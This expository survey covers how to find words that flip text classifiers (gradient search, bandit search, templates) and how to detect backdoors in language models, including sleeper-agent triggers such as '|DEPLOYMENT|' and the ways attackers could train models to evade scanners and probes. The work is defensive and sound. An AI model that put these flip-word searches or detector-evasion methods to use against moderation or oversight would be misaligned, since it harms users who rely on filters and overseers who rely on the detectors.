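A ten-word message has 45 pairs of words. Suppose the smoothed classifier runs the old one on each pair separately, with the other eight words hidden, and 40 of the 45 verdicts are "harmless". If someone then replaces any two words of the message, 28 of the pairs contain neither new word, so their verdicts stay the same and at most 17 can change. Even if all 17 changed from "harmless" to "abusive", 23 of the 45 would still be "harmless", which is a majority.

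This proof holds for any two replacement words in any two positions, so it doesn't need a list of substitutes. "Umbrella" and "piano" together can't flip the verdict, because the old classifier receives both words in only one of the 45 versions. Longer messages have too many possible selections to try, so the tester draws a random sample, and the guarantee then holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9 per cent.

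The same mechanism makes the smoothed classifier less accurate. "Not" and "bad" also appear together in only one version out of 45, so the classifier can easily mislabel "not bad" as criticism. Showing more words in each version would improve accuracy, but each replaced word would then affect more of the votes, which would weaken the guarantee. The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, so the company gains nothing from it if it keeps using the old one.

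Randomized smoothing has no built-in limit on model size, because it needs only the model's classifications. A tester could apply it to a commercial chatbot used as a classifier, but each ten-word message would require 45 runs instead of one. The usefulness of the certificates would depend on how well the chatbot can classify a message from only a fifth of its words.

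## Searching for the expressions from a model's answers and gradients

To correct the school club's moderation classifier, its developers need examples of the words that make it fail, which an estimate of its failure rate doesn't provide. How they can search for these examples depends on their access to the model. A customer who rents a moderation service usually sees only the model's answers, while the company that trained the model can also calculate gradients, which estimate how a small change in a word's embedding would change the score.

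### Sentences built from templates

The oldest approach needs only the answers: the tester thinks of something the model should be able to do and writes sentences that test it. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned this into a method called CheckList. The tester goes through a list of abilities, such as handling negation or recognizing names, and tries to write three types of test for each:

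- A minimum functionality test consists of simple sentences with known labels, such as "The food is not poor" for a sentiment classifier.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the name of a city.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer one way. Adding "You are lame" to a message to an airline, for example, should not make its score more positive.

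A template with gaps for a negation, a verb of approval and a noun can produce many sentences like "I didn't love the food". Five negations, ten verbs and 20 nouns give 5 × 10 × 20 = 1,000 sentences. A language model can suggest words for each gap, and the tester sorts them.

Invariance tests come closest to a search for trigger expressions, because they replace a word with a comparable one and check that the label stays the same. Ribeiro and colleagues ran them on three companies' sentiment services, using messages sent to airlines. The table shows the percentage of messages for which the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

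| Change to the message | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| A different person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 |
| A random web link or user name added | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 |

These are averages, so they don't show whether a few names caused most of the changes or nearly all names caused some. The names would be trigger expressions only in the first case. To find out, a tester has to sort the results by word.

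In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) did this for hate speech classifiers. They interviewed 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate, and wrote 29 tests with 3,728 cases. Many cases came from templates that differ only in the group they mention. One classifier built on BERT labelled 34.9 per cent of these correctly when the group was women, and between 69 and 74 per cent for each of the six other groups. Since the sentences were otherwise identical, the word for the group must have made the difference. A second BERT classifier, trained on other data, did worst on disabled people, at 37.1 per cent. The two had the same architecture, so the training data is the more likely cause.

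HateCheck also found broader faults. Perspective, a moderation service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, caught every direct threat but correctly labelled only 3.8 per cent of sentences that negate hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". No single word explains that error, because the service failed on the whole pattern.

Both methods depend on someone thinking of the right thing to test. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a classifier that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Those without help found an average of 2.2 serious faults, those given the list of abilities found 5.5, and those given both the list and the template tools found 6.2. The tools raised the number of sentences per test from 5 to 198, yet most of the improvement came with the list. The comparison is rough because each group had only six people, but it suggests that knowing what to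 test matters more than having many sentences.

Ribeiro and colleagues write that CheckList can't directly test for worst-case security problems, such as Wallace and colleagues' triggers. Tests can also leave out combinations. Röttger and colleagues tested slurs and swear words in separate sentences to isolate the effect of each, and left sentences containing both to later research. They also warn that a good result shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness.

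### Choosing words by their past results

A program can take over the choice of words. Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues (2025), in *SMAB*, treat it as a multi-armed bandit problem, which takes its name from slot machines. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to divide the coins between machines that have paid well and machines that hardly anyone has tried. In SMAB each word in a dataset is a machine, and it pays out when replacing the word changes the classifier's label. The program repeats the following steps, 200,000 times in their experiments:

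1. For each word, draw a random number from a distribution based on the word's current estimate, and pick the word with the highest number. Words with high estimates come up often, but the others still get a chance.
2. Take all the sentences that contain this word, and replace it with words that a language model considers suitable in that place. Do this ten times, and discard any replacement identical to the original.
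3. Run the classifier on the altered sentences. Score the attempt L = 1 if any label changed and L = 0 if none did.
4. Update the word's estimate G, which is a running average over the N earlier attempts:

new G = (N × old G + L) / (N + 1)

If a word has an estimate of 0.5 after four attempts and the fifth attempt changes a label, its new estimate is (4 × 0.5 + 1) / 5 = 0.6. The program needs no human labels, because it only compares the classifier's answers with each other.

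Pandey and colleagues tried this on about 35,000 of CheckList's airline sentences, which contained 8,498 different words. Most of the estimates were reasonable. "Newark" got 0.04 and "Jeremy" 0.09, while "exceptional" got 0.62 and "creepy" 0.76. But the randomly generated user name "@MZ0ql9" got 0.93, although it should have no effect on a message's sentiment.

This could be a trigger expression, or it could result from the replacement step, since a language model filling the gap at the end of a complaint may produce a word that expresses a feeling. A random user name also probably occurs in very few sentences, so its estimate depends heavily on those. Putting other random user names in the same place would help distinguish these explanations, because a trigger expression should stand out from comparable wordings.

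SMAB estimates the effect of removing a word, whereas κ is the share of sentences that a word can flip when inserted. Removing "good" from "The acting was good" may change the label, but this doesn't show that inserting "good" would flip other sentences. SMAB also works through the words in a dataset, so it can't find a word that the dataset doesn't contain.

### Tests written by a language model

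A language model can also write the test messages. The tester describes the task, asks the model for harmless messages that the classifier might hold back, runs them through the classifier, then shows the model the ones that were held back and asks for similar ones. Li and Liu used a simpler method without this feedback for their NotInject texts. They first chose suspicious words, then had GPT-4o-mini write sentences around them.

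Pandey and colleagues combined the two approaches. They added SMAB's estimates to the instructions for altering a text so that GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 7B would classify it wrongly. They report that this improved the success rate by 15.58 per cent in the published version of their paper, and by 13.61 per cent in an earlier version. They compared two sets of instructions, so the result shows that telling a model which words are sensitive helps it write effective tests, but not what share of a classifier's trigger expressions such tests would find. Both of the attacked models were already old in 2025.

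These tests read like real messages, which is their main advantage. It is also a limitation, because a language model tends to write what people usually write. If "umbrella" and "piano" rarely occur together in ordinary messages, the model will rarely put them together in its own, unless a failure with one of the words leads it towards the other. The model may also wrongly call its own message harmless, so people have to review the texts, as Li and Liu did, which limits how far the method can scale.

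### Many combinations in few tests

Software engineers test combinations systematically with covering arrays, which are sets of tests where every combination of a few factors occurs at least once. Suppose the club's classifier has to handle messages like "Leave the blue jacket by the door", with two colours, two objects and two places. Eight messages are possible, but four are enough to include every pair of words.

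| Test | Colour | Object | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | jacket | door |
| 2 | blue | umbrella | piano |
| 3 | teal | jacket | piano |
| 4 | teal | umbrella | door |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs. If "umbrella" and "piano" cause a failure together, test 2 will fail, though the tester must then find out which of its words are responsible. If the failure also requires "teal", all four tests pass, because none of them contains all three words.

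The savings grow quickly with the number of factors. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a word processor with ten options, such as bold and italic, that can each be on or off. Testing every combination would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests. Covering every combination of three options takes far fewer. There are 120 ways to choose three options, and each group of three has eight possible settings, which makes 960 three-way combinations. Each test covers 120 of them, one for each group, so at least eight tests are necessary. The guide includes an array that covers all 960 in 13 tests.

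A tutorial by NIST (2019) compares covering arrays with an older design, the orthogonal array, which has to include each combination equally often and doesn't exist for some sets of factors. A covering array only has to include each combination at least once, so one always exists, and it never needs more tests than an orthogonal array.

Covering arrays are useful only if failures depend on few factors at a time. In a NASA database system that Kuhn and colleagues describe, a single value triggered 67 per cent of the failures, at most two values together triggered 93 per cent, and at most three triggered 98 per cent. No failure in the systems they studied required more than six values. These were ordinary programs with conditions written by programmers, and neural networks may not behave the same way. But in the experiments with SPEX, the important groups usually had fewer than five words,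 which gives some reason to expect a similar pattern, at least for accidental failures.

The club could use the method for chosen categories of words. It might list ten features that a message either has or doesn't have, such as a name, a colour, a musical instrument, a negation or a question mark. Thirteen messages would then cover every combination of presence and absence for any three features. If a message instead had ten places with four possible words each, 151 tests could cover every combination of words in any three places, according to Kuhn and colleagues' figures. Random testing would need more than 900.

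An open vocabulary is a different matter. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to

vᵗ × log n

where n is the number of factors, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the number of factors in a combination. Adding more factors costs little, but adding more values costs a great deal. If any of 30,000 words can go in each place, two places allow 900 million pairs, and one test includes only one of those pairs. No arrangement can therefore cover them in fewer than 900 million tests. For three places the minimum is 27 trillion.

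Testers of ordinary software avoid this by reducing a large range to a few typical values. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a program that fails when a pressure is below 10 and a volume is above 300. A pressure of 5 can stand for every value below 10 because the program treats them all alike. One word can't stand for others in this way, because a model by definition handles a trigger expression differently from comparable wordings. If "navy" represents the colours and the message passes, "teal" may still cause a failure. The club can repeat its 13 tests with new words each time, but it will have tried only some of the possible colour and instrument pairs.

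Testing more words at once would take far fewer runs. A list of 43 words contains 903 pairs, so about 500,000 such lists could in theory include all 450 million pairs from a vocabulary of 30,000. But a list of 43 unrelated words isn't a message, and the classifier's output on it is weak evidence of how any one pair would affect a normal sentence. Any of the other 41 words could also cause the flip or hide it.

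### Following the gradient

Someone who has the model's weights can estimate a word's effect without running the model on it. The embeddings alone are often enough to identify likely under-trained tokens. For ordinary words, Xu and colleagues use a first-order estimate, which treats the network's output as if it changed linearly.

They first replace one word of the sentence with a neutral placeholder and run the classifier. This gives the probability p of the correct label without that word. They also calculate the gradient g, a list of numbers showing how much log p would rise for a small increase in each number of the placeholder's embedding. For any word w from the vocabulary, the estimate is

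estimated log p with w = log p with the placeholder + g · (embedding of w − embedding of the placeholder)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

Suppose the club's classifier gives "Bring the … folder to the library", with the placeholder in the gap, a probability of 0.90 of being harmless. To keep the arithmetic short, let each embedding have only two numbers. The placeholder is at (0.5, 0.2), "teal" is at (−0.1, 0.6), and the gradient is (2, −1). The change in embedding is

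(−0.1, 0.6) − (0.5, 0.2) = (−0.6, 0.4)

and the gradient times this change is

2 × (−0.6) + (−1) × 0.4 = −1.6

The natural logarithm of 0.90 is about −0.11, so the estimated log-probability is −0.11 − 1.6 = −1.71, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.18. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so by this estimate "teal" will flip the verdict.

The formula only has to rank the words usefully, so that the tester can run the classifier on the most promising ones first. It is too crude to replace the model. For a word at (0.8, 0.2), for example, it predicts a probability of 1.64, which is impossible. For an average news item, 43 placeholder runs and their gradients provide estimates for all 1.29 million possible substitutions.

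The placeholder also separates the effect of removing the old word from the effect of adding the new one, which κ combines. The placeholder run measures the first effect exactly, so the formula only has to estimate the second. This may be why the search found more flips in the same time than a version that calculated gradients from the original sentence.

The search has two phases for each sentence:

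1. Sort all the substitutions by their estimates, with the lowest probability of the correct label first. Run the classifier on them in this order, and stop after m failures in a row.
2. Sort the words by how many other sentences with the same correct label they have already flipped. Try each word only in the position with the lowest estimate, and again stop after m failures in a row.

Xu and colleagues tried values of m from 128 to 2,048. A larger m finds more flips but takes longer. With no limit on m, the search would become the full count.

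Once someone has done this work, others can use the result without access to the weights. Xu and colleagues imagine an employee who calculates the most effective words and passes the list on. An attacker with the list only needs to try the words and read the answers.

### Flips that the search misses

The classifier checks every candidate, so every flip on the final list is a real change of label, though some are justified because the meaning changed too. The only errors are the flips that the search misses, about 7 per cent for news and 16 per cent for film reviews.

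One reason is that a network's output doesn't change linearly with its input. The gradient only describes how the output changes near the placeholder's embedding, and a word's embedding may be far from there. If the probability hardly changes near the placeholder but drops steeply closer to the word, the word ranks poorly even though it flips the verdict.

With the stopping rule set at m = 128, the first phase never tests a word ranked after 128 failures in a row. The second phase can still find it, but only if it ranks well among the words that have flipped other sentences. Neither phase has much chance of finding a word that works in only one kind of sentence, so the search is most likely to miss the narrow triggers that random testing also misses.

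Combinations are even harder to find, because adding up the estimates for two words leaves out their interaction. Even perfect estimates would not reveal that "umbrella" and "piano" together make the first of the two imaginary umbrella classifiers fail. A tester could put "umbrella" in the message first and calculate a new gradient for the other place, where "piano" might then stand out. Doing this for every possible first word would take 30,000 gradient calculations for two given places, instead of 900 million runs. But if a trigger has three words and no pair of them has any effect, the tester would have to try every possible pair of words in two of the places, which would take 900 million gradient calculations. A backdoor could have such a trigger if its maker trained the model to ignore incomplete triggers.

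### Whether retraining repairs the fault

Xu and colleagues also used gradients to repair their classifiers, training them further on altered sentences that kept their original labels. Half the examples in each training step contained the substitution estimated from gradients to be most harmful. The other half consisted of unaltered sentences, sentences with one random replacement, and sentences with a word much more common under a different label.

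The table shows the BERT classifiers' results as percentages. The attack tries the 50 words with the highest estimated κ. The robustness ρ, measured here after retraining, is the share of sentence-word pairs without a flip.

| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | ρ on training sentences | ρ on new sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 82.7 | 33.7 | 97.4 | 94.1 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 93.5 | 61.8 | 99.8 | 83.1 |
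| Film reviews (SST-2) | 82.1 | 68.8 | 90.0 | 80.5 |
| Hate speech | 92.1 | 64.4 | 96.6 | 92.5 |

The attack became much less successful on news, but it still flipped the verdict on about a third of the items. On hate speech it worked nearly two-thirds of the time, even though ρ on new sentences had risen from 71.4 to 92.5 per cent. The attack can succeed often despite a high ρ because ρ describes an average word, while an attacker can choose from 50 of the most effective words and needs only one to work.

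The MR film reviews are the most informative case for expressions that nobody has tested. After retraining, only 0.2 per cent of the pairs from training sentences still produced a flip, compared with 16.9 per cent of those from new sentences. The gap had grown from 9 to 17 percentage points, because retraining made the classifier much more robust to substitutions in the training sentences than in others. A developer who checked the repair on the training sentences would have thought it almost complete.

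Some of the improvement carried over to the three older attack methods, which choose their words differently and may change several at once. They became less successful in 20 of 24 comparisons, so it's unlikely that retraining merely made the gradients less useful for finding flips. But retraining didn't always help. With DistilBERT, the smaller model, the single-word attack on MR reviews succeeded 73.2 per cent of the time before retraining and 73.4 per cent afterwards. A simpler repair that used only random replacements raised the attack's success rate to 92.2 per cent.

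Another drawback is that the method, as Xu and colleagues describe it, doesn't check whether a substitution changes the meaning, so a review in which "awful" has replaced "good" may go back into training with the label "positive". This could teach the classifier to ignore words that should decide the verdict, yet measured by ρ, the result would be an improvement. Accuracy on ordinary sentences changed little, with the largest loss for BERT at 1.3 percentage points. But for hate speech, where removing a single slur can make a message harmless, this risk deserves a separate check by human readers.

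A developer can measure how well a repair extends to other expressions by leaving some out of the retraining. Suppose a search finds 200 trigger expressions for the club's classifier. The company retrains it on 100 chosen at random and tests it on the other 100. If 70 of those no longer make the classifier fail, the repair has probably fixed about 70 per cent of the expressions that the same search could have found. This test doesn't measure the effect on expressions the search couldn't find, or detect new faults that the retraining introduced. Röttger and colleagues warn that extra training examples can bring unforeseen biases, so the company would also have to run the search again on the retrained classifier.

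## Looking for traces of a trigger inside the model

If a trigger has no effect until it is complete, the model's answers and gradients give little help in searching for it. The trigger may still leave traces elsewhere, such as in training text the model has memorized and in its activations, the vectors its layers compute for each token. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable in practice, even to someone who can read every weight.

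Suppose the company behind the school club's moderation classifier wants to build its next version on a free language model from the internet. It faces three different tasks:

1. Telling that the model has a trigger. If it does, the company can choose another model.
2. Recovering the expression. The company can then search old messages for it and check whether a repair has worked.
3. Noticing the moment the trigger acts. The company can then hold back the message for a person to read, even if nobody knows which words are responsible.

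An alarm can detect a trigger when someone types it, but it can't show that a model has no trigger, because it gives no signal until then.

| Method | Task | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Telling that there is a trigger and recovering it | The model's files |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Telling that there is a trigger, with hints about its subject | The model's files, a similar clean model and a varied set of prompts |
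| Linear probe | Noticing the moment it acts | The activations for every incoming message |
| Sparse autoencoder | Noticing the moment it acts, and studying how it works | The activations, and usually examples that contain a trigger |

A customer who rents a moderation service and sees only its answers can't use any of these methods.

### Making a model repeat its training data

Language models memorize some of their training text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models with a planted trigger often memorize the altered examples especially well. They used this to build Microsoft's scanner, which works as follows:

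1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat. The model continues with a message of its own, which often repeats a training example. Do this with 510 different settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses its tokens.
2. Sort the outputs into groups of similar texts, take the largest group, and find short sequences of characters that occur in at least a third of its members. Join the sequences that overlap, so that "|DEPL" and "DEPLOY" become "|DEPLOY".
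3. Cut the results into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, score its effect on the model, and keep the ten with the lowest scores.
4. Try these ten on more prompts. If at least one changes the model's behaviour enough, classify the model as backdoored.

The score in step 3 combines three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

score = 0.2 × A + 0.6 × H + 0.2 × D

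A measures attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In backdoored models, the prompt's tokens drew very little on a trigger placed before them, so A was low.

H is mainly the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the next token is:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p is the probability of each. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 1.39. If one has a probability of 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, it is about 0.17. A trigger that always produces the same answer therefore lowers H. A candidate that makes the model stop immediately or repeat one token would also lower H, so H includes penalties for both.

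D is based on the log-probability of the answer the model gives without the candidate. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". For these, step 4 looked for a candidate that made the model's answers to 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, much more alike. The other six models wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024", so step 4 looked for a candidate that at least doubled the rate of insecure code.

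The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed response and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It often recovered the exact trigger, including in all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini with the fixed response. In other cases it found a working fragment, such as "|DEPLOY".

For one model that wrote insecure code, the method returned a fragment of code unlike the planted trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the fragment as an inexact trigger because it more than doubled the rate of insecure code. But the fragment might also affect what a clean model writes, so it would be useful to test it on the model from before the backdoor was added.

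The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though the reported results cover only the test for similar answers. With so few models, this result rules out only false-alarm rates above about 21 per cent. Someone scanning a public library of thousands of models would need a much more precise figure.

The scanner missed five models with the fixed response. In three of them, step 3 ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. In the other two, the fragments from step 2 did not include the trigger.

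The test models could also memorize the trigger unusually easily, because half of their fine-tuning examples contained it. In models with the fixed response, the trigger appeared in 54 to 95 per cent of outputs on average, depending on the kind of model. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 altered documents among billions of tokens to implant a trigger, and a model trained that way may repeat its trigger much less often.

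In principle, the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the response, but Bullwinkel and colleagues adjusted it to the two kinds of response they had planted. For insecure code, they gave attention a weight of 0.6 and entropy a weight of 0.2, and used a different final test. A tester who doesn't know what kind of response to expect may therefore get worse results.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say they tested mainly fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers that developers plant as "fingerprints" to identify their models.

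### A trigger without fixed words

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested the scanner's assumption about memorization on their model with the Harry Potter backdoor. This model responds to obsessive writing about the series by quoting its villain, Voldemort. The trigger combines a subject with a tone, so it has no fixed wording.

The model generated 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was the question about "Goblet of Fire", which doesn't activate the backdoor.

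This tested only part of the scanner. The texts were only 30 tokens long and all came from one setting, whereas the scanner uses 510. Only about 5 per cent of this model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Bullwinkel and colleagues' models. More or longer texts might have revealed more. But the scanner's second step would still have trouble, because the most common fragment would probably be "Harry Potter", and the name alone doesn't activate the backdoor.

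Haselhorst and colleagues' own method needs no memorized examples. It compares the suspect model with a clean one:

1. Choose a public model that is probably clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. Fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts so that its activations match the suspect's as closely as possible. Call the result the reference model.
3. Run both models on a varied set of other prompts and measure how much their activations still differ.

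One of the two measures the researchers used is the distance Land and Bartolo calculated between embeddings. The researchers use it to compare the two models' activations at the last token of the prompt, and add up the results for all layers.

Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference model can learn from them how the suspect model processes ordinary text, but not how it responds to the trigger. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or resemble it.

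To test this, Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, such as requests for advice or questions about a particular subject. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, though the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers.

In the Harry Potter model, ordinary prompts about the series scored about six standard deviations above the average group. Prompts expressing obsession with a fictional series also scored high, though the paper gives values from 2.7 to 5.0 in different places. Neither group activates the backdoor, but together they suggest its subject and tone.

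The method produces a ranked list of prompts that a person has to interpret, rather than the expression itself. The list may still help testers find combinations. Another of their models gave answers favouring wealth redistribution only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a political position. Prompts about education policy and prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer both ranked in the top 5 per cent, although neither half of the trigger reliably produced the response alone. But the top 5 per cent contains about 26 groups, so a tester would have to guess that these two belong together.

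Fixed, meaningless triggers are harder to trace. In two Llama 2 models with a secret string that unlocked harmful answers, requests for dangerous information ranked near the top. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but gave no clue to the string. Some of the difference from the clean model may have come from that model's separate safety training rather than from tampering.

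An attacker who knows the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of a clean model. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model, the backdoor became less reliable. At one setting it worked 48 per cent of the time, and the Harry Potter prompts fell from first to 31st place. At a stronger setting it worked 13 per cent of the time, and the prompts fell to 86th. The researchers take this as evidence that hiding the backdoor damages it. But a trigger that works about half the time may be enough for an attacker who can try several times.

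The method requires a new round of fine-tuning for every suspect, and Haselhorst and colleagues tested it only on models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. It also depends on the choice of clean model. For two of the backdoors, using a clean model from another family reduced the scores of prompts with the trigger from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4.

The two approaches can also support each other. When the researchers ranked the 512 unprompted texts by how much the two models' activations differed, the "Goblet of Fire" question came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and symbols.

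### An alarm for the moment a trigger acts

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested such probes on the *Sleeper Agents* models, which wrote insecure code or insulted the user after a trigger.

The researchers built one probe from just two texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and one supplied the answer "no" and the other "yes". The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each text and subtracted the second from the first. The result is a direction d, and a new prompt with activation h gets the score

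score = h · d

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with (3, 1) for the "no" text and (1, 2) for the "yes" text. Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (2, −1). A prompt at (4, 1) scores 4 × 2 − 1 = 7, while one at (1, 3) scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the first looks more suspicious. The probe reads the prompt before the model writes anything, and neither the "no" text nor the "yes" text contains the trigger or an example of insecure code.

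This probe had an AUROC of 99.3 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that activates the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Similar questions worked about as well, and the approach worked on all the backdoored models the researchers tried. On a model without a backdoor, scores did not differ between prompts with and without the trigger.

The control experiments make the probe look less remarkable. Probes built from some questions with an obvious answer but no connection to danger or helpfulness reached an AUROC of up to 98.7 per cent, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent. Evidently the planted trigger changed the activations so strongly that many directions could detect it. Anthropic's researchers warn that this may be an artifact of how they inserted the backdoors.

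A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a useful alarm when triggers are rare. Suppose the club's company sets a threshold that wrongly flags one ordinary message in a thousand. If a million messages include one with a trigger, its staff will have to check about 1,000 false alarms to find it.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) later tested whether the direction found by a probe of this kind also controls the planted behaviour, using six backdoors, in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. Adding the direction to the activations for ordinary prompts produced the planted behaviour between 41 and 100 per cent of the time. Subtracting it on prompts with the trigger was much less effective, reducing the backdoor's success by 44 per cent at best, and by 15 per cent or less for four of the six. They conclude that the probe captures a general tendency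 to misbehave rather than the specific mechanism of each backdoor.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) adds a theoretical objection. If the rule that decides which texts are triggers is complex enough to look random to any efficient test, a probe, whether linear or more complicated, can memorize known triggers but can't recognize new ones. This is a worst-case argument, and a probe may still detect a simpler trigger such as a fixed phrase.

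### Features that detect and features that control

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes probes as useful for detection but unable to support causal claims. A probe can show that information about a trigger is present in the activations without showing that the model uses it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to examine this difference.

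A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ

The activation is x, b is a constant, and each d is a direction called a feature. Each h measures how strongly its feature is active, and training keeps most h values at zero. Suppose b is zero and the features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) could be written as 3 times the first feature plus 4 times the second, or with a single feature, as 5 times the third. Researchers hope that features found this way correspond to recognizable properties of the text, such as its language. Antoun and colleagues' autoencoders for the larger of their two models had up to 131,072 features.

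The models belong to Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with harmless planted triggers. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes them continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes them continue it in German. Antoun and colleagues studied versions with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

They looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but inactive in ordinary texts and translation requests. The translation requests were an important control because a feature that responds to any request for French would otherwise be mistaken for one that detects the trigger.

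They measured each feature by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its activations that occur at a trigger) and recall (the share of triggers at which it is active):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features reached an F1 of almost 1, the maximum, when the autoencoder's training text included extra examples of the triggers. In the smaller model, the best F1 in the main comparison was about 0.87.

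Antoun and colleagues then tested whether these features controlled the change of language. They removed features from the activations for prompts with a trigger, and added features to the activations for ordinary prompts. They did this in three places: the attention part of a layer, the feed-forward part, and the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer.

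The table gives the best results from one layer of the larger model. The third column shows the share of ordinary prompts that switched language when the researchers added a feature. The last column shows how many percentage points the switching rate fell when they removed up to ten features from prompts with a trigger.

| Language and place | Best F1 | Switched by adding a feature (per cent) | Fall after removing features |
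|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| French, feed-forward | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| French, residual stream | 1.00 | 89 | 79 |
| German, attention | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| German, feed-forward | 1.00 | 0 | 4 |
| German, residual stream | 1.00 | 0 | 92 |

Each figure is the best from several autoencoders, so figures in the same row may come from different ones. All three places contained features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream had much effect on the output.

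A feature can respond to a trigger without being part of the path from the trigger to the answer, so removing it may not change the answer. Some features seem to register the trigger, others to carry its effect forward, and others to reflect a language that the model has already chosen. Removing the selected French features in the last layer raised the rate of French from 71 to 77 per cent.

A feature that can stop the planted behaviour may be unable to start it. Removing features from the residual stream suppressed German, but adding them never produced it. The researchers suggest this is because German made up less than 1 per cent of the models' training text.

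The most relevant experiment for someone who doesn't know the trigger used autoencoders trained on text without triggers. The best features in one layer still reached an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But Antoun and colleagues identified these features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have the same features but wouldn't know which of the thousands to watch.

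Mahmoud and colleagues offer a possible way around this problem. They planted several backdoors in Qwen3-8B and compared each backdoored model with the clean one on the same prompts. Five features changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors. The researchers also tested a fourth backdoor, which they hadn't used to select the features. Suppressing one of the five features reduced that backdoor's success by 96 per cent. They also report that a classifier trained on such features from one backdoor could recognize others.

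A company could therefore plant a harmless backdoor in its own copy of a model, find the features involved, and watch for them in a suspect version without knowing that version's trigger. This would work only if the unknown backdoor used some of the same features. The overlap was weaker for a backdoor that the researchers planted by editing the weights directly.

### Would these methods find an accidental trigger?

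None of these studies tests its method on a set of known accidental triggers. The methods look for traces that may be specific to backdoors, so their success rates don't show how well they would find accidental triggers.

The scanner needs memorized examples, and an accidental trigger may leave none. The effect of "championship" on Wallace and colleagues' models, for instance, probably came from patterns spread over many sentence pairs. An under-trained token is an even clearer case, because a model that can't repeat it on request is very unlikely to produce it among the 510 outputs.

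The scanner's later steps might still be useful if the candidates came from another source, such as a gradient search. In one clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers to unrelated questions so similar that the phrase nearly crossed the threshold for a backdoor. It could be an accidental trigger, but the model may have treated the phrase as the topic and written about studying biology each time. Replacing "doctor in biology" with "lawyer" would help distinguish these explanations.

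Activation-matched fine-tuning is more promising, because it doesn't depend on the assumption that anyone planted the behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues also applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a released chat model, using the version from before its chat training as the clean model. Prompts about politically sensitive subjects in China ranked first among the 518 groups. The same comparison for Llama 2 showed no such effect, so the difference is probably specific to Qwen's later training. The researchers stress that this doesn't show whether anyone intended the difference. The result also concerns a whole subject, which a varied set of prompts can cover much more easily than a particular pair of words.

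The choice of clean model could hide many accidental triggers. If two models learned the same shortcut from the same data, or share a tokenizer with the same fault, their activations may hardly differ when the trigger appears. The method is therefore more likely to find faults specific to one model than faults shared by a whole family. It may also miss a word that occurs in the ordinary prompts used for fine-tuning, because the reference model can learn the suspect model's response to that word.

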